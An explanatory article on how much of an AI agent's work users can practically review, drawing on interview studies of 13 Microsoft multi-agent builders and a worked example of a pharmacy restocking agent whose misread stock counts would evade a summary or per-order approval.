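An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in a series of actions, such as searching, editing files or placing orders. Its user has to judge the whole series, and an early mistake can affect everything that follows. In *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters*, Naik, Toombs and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 Microsoft employees who had built systems in which several agents work together. The employees described agents passing errors on to one another and getting stuck in unproductive loops. Some also said that behavior became harder to predict as they added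 agents.

*So There's a Catch-22 Here* (Naik, Passi and colleagues, 2026) apparently uses the same interviews to study what these builders meant by transparency. Their answers depended on who needed the information. For finding faults, they wanted detailed logs of what information each agent had, what it fetched, and which tool it chose and why. One thought it was too early to design this kind of transparency for ordinary users. Another said users needed a clear explanation of how the system works and of its pros and cons. Two wanted plain statements of a product's limits, and one of them said companies list what a product can do but very rarely what it can't.

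These needs can conflict. Naik and colleagues warn that the detail developers need may overwhelm users, while a simplified account may leave out what an auditor needs. The "catch-22" in the title is a separate problem. One builder said transparency is essential for long-term trust, but customers first want proof that a system works. Companies may therefore put off transparency until people already depend on the product. Another builder said developers usually start thinking about transparency only when something goes wrong. These are the opinions of 13 people at one company, and the interviews didn't test how any display affected users.

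One way to choose what to show is to consider how long it takes to check. Suppose an agent restocks a pharmacy by reading 150 stock records, comparing 40 prices and placing 10 orders. At 15 seconds per action, the pharmacist would need 50 minutes to read the full log, and might as well do the ordering herself. A summary of the 10 orders would take two and a half minutes to read, but it could hide an important mistake. For example, if the agent had misread 40 boxes in stock as 4, its order for more would look sensible.

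The product could instead show each order beside the stock record behind it and ask for approval before placing it. She could check all 10 orders in about five minutes. But she would still miss any medicine the agent failed to order because it misread 4 boxes as 40. To find such errors, she would have to check some of the 140 records that didn't lead to an order.
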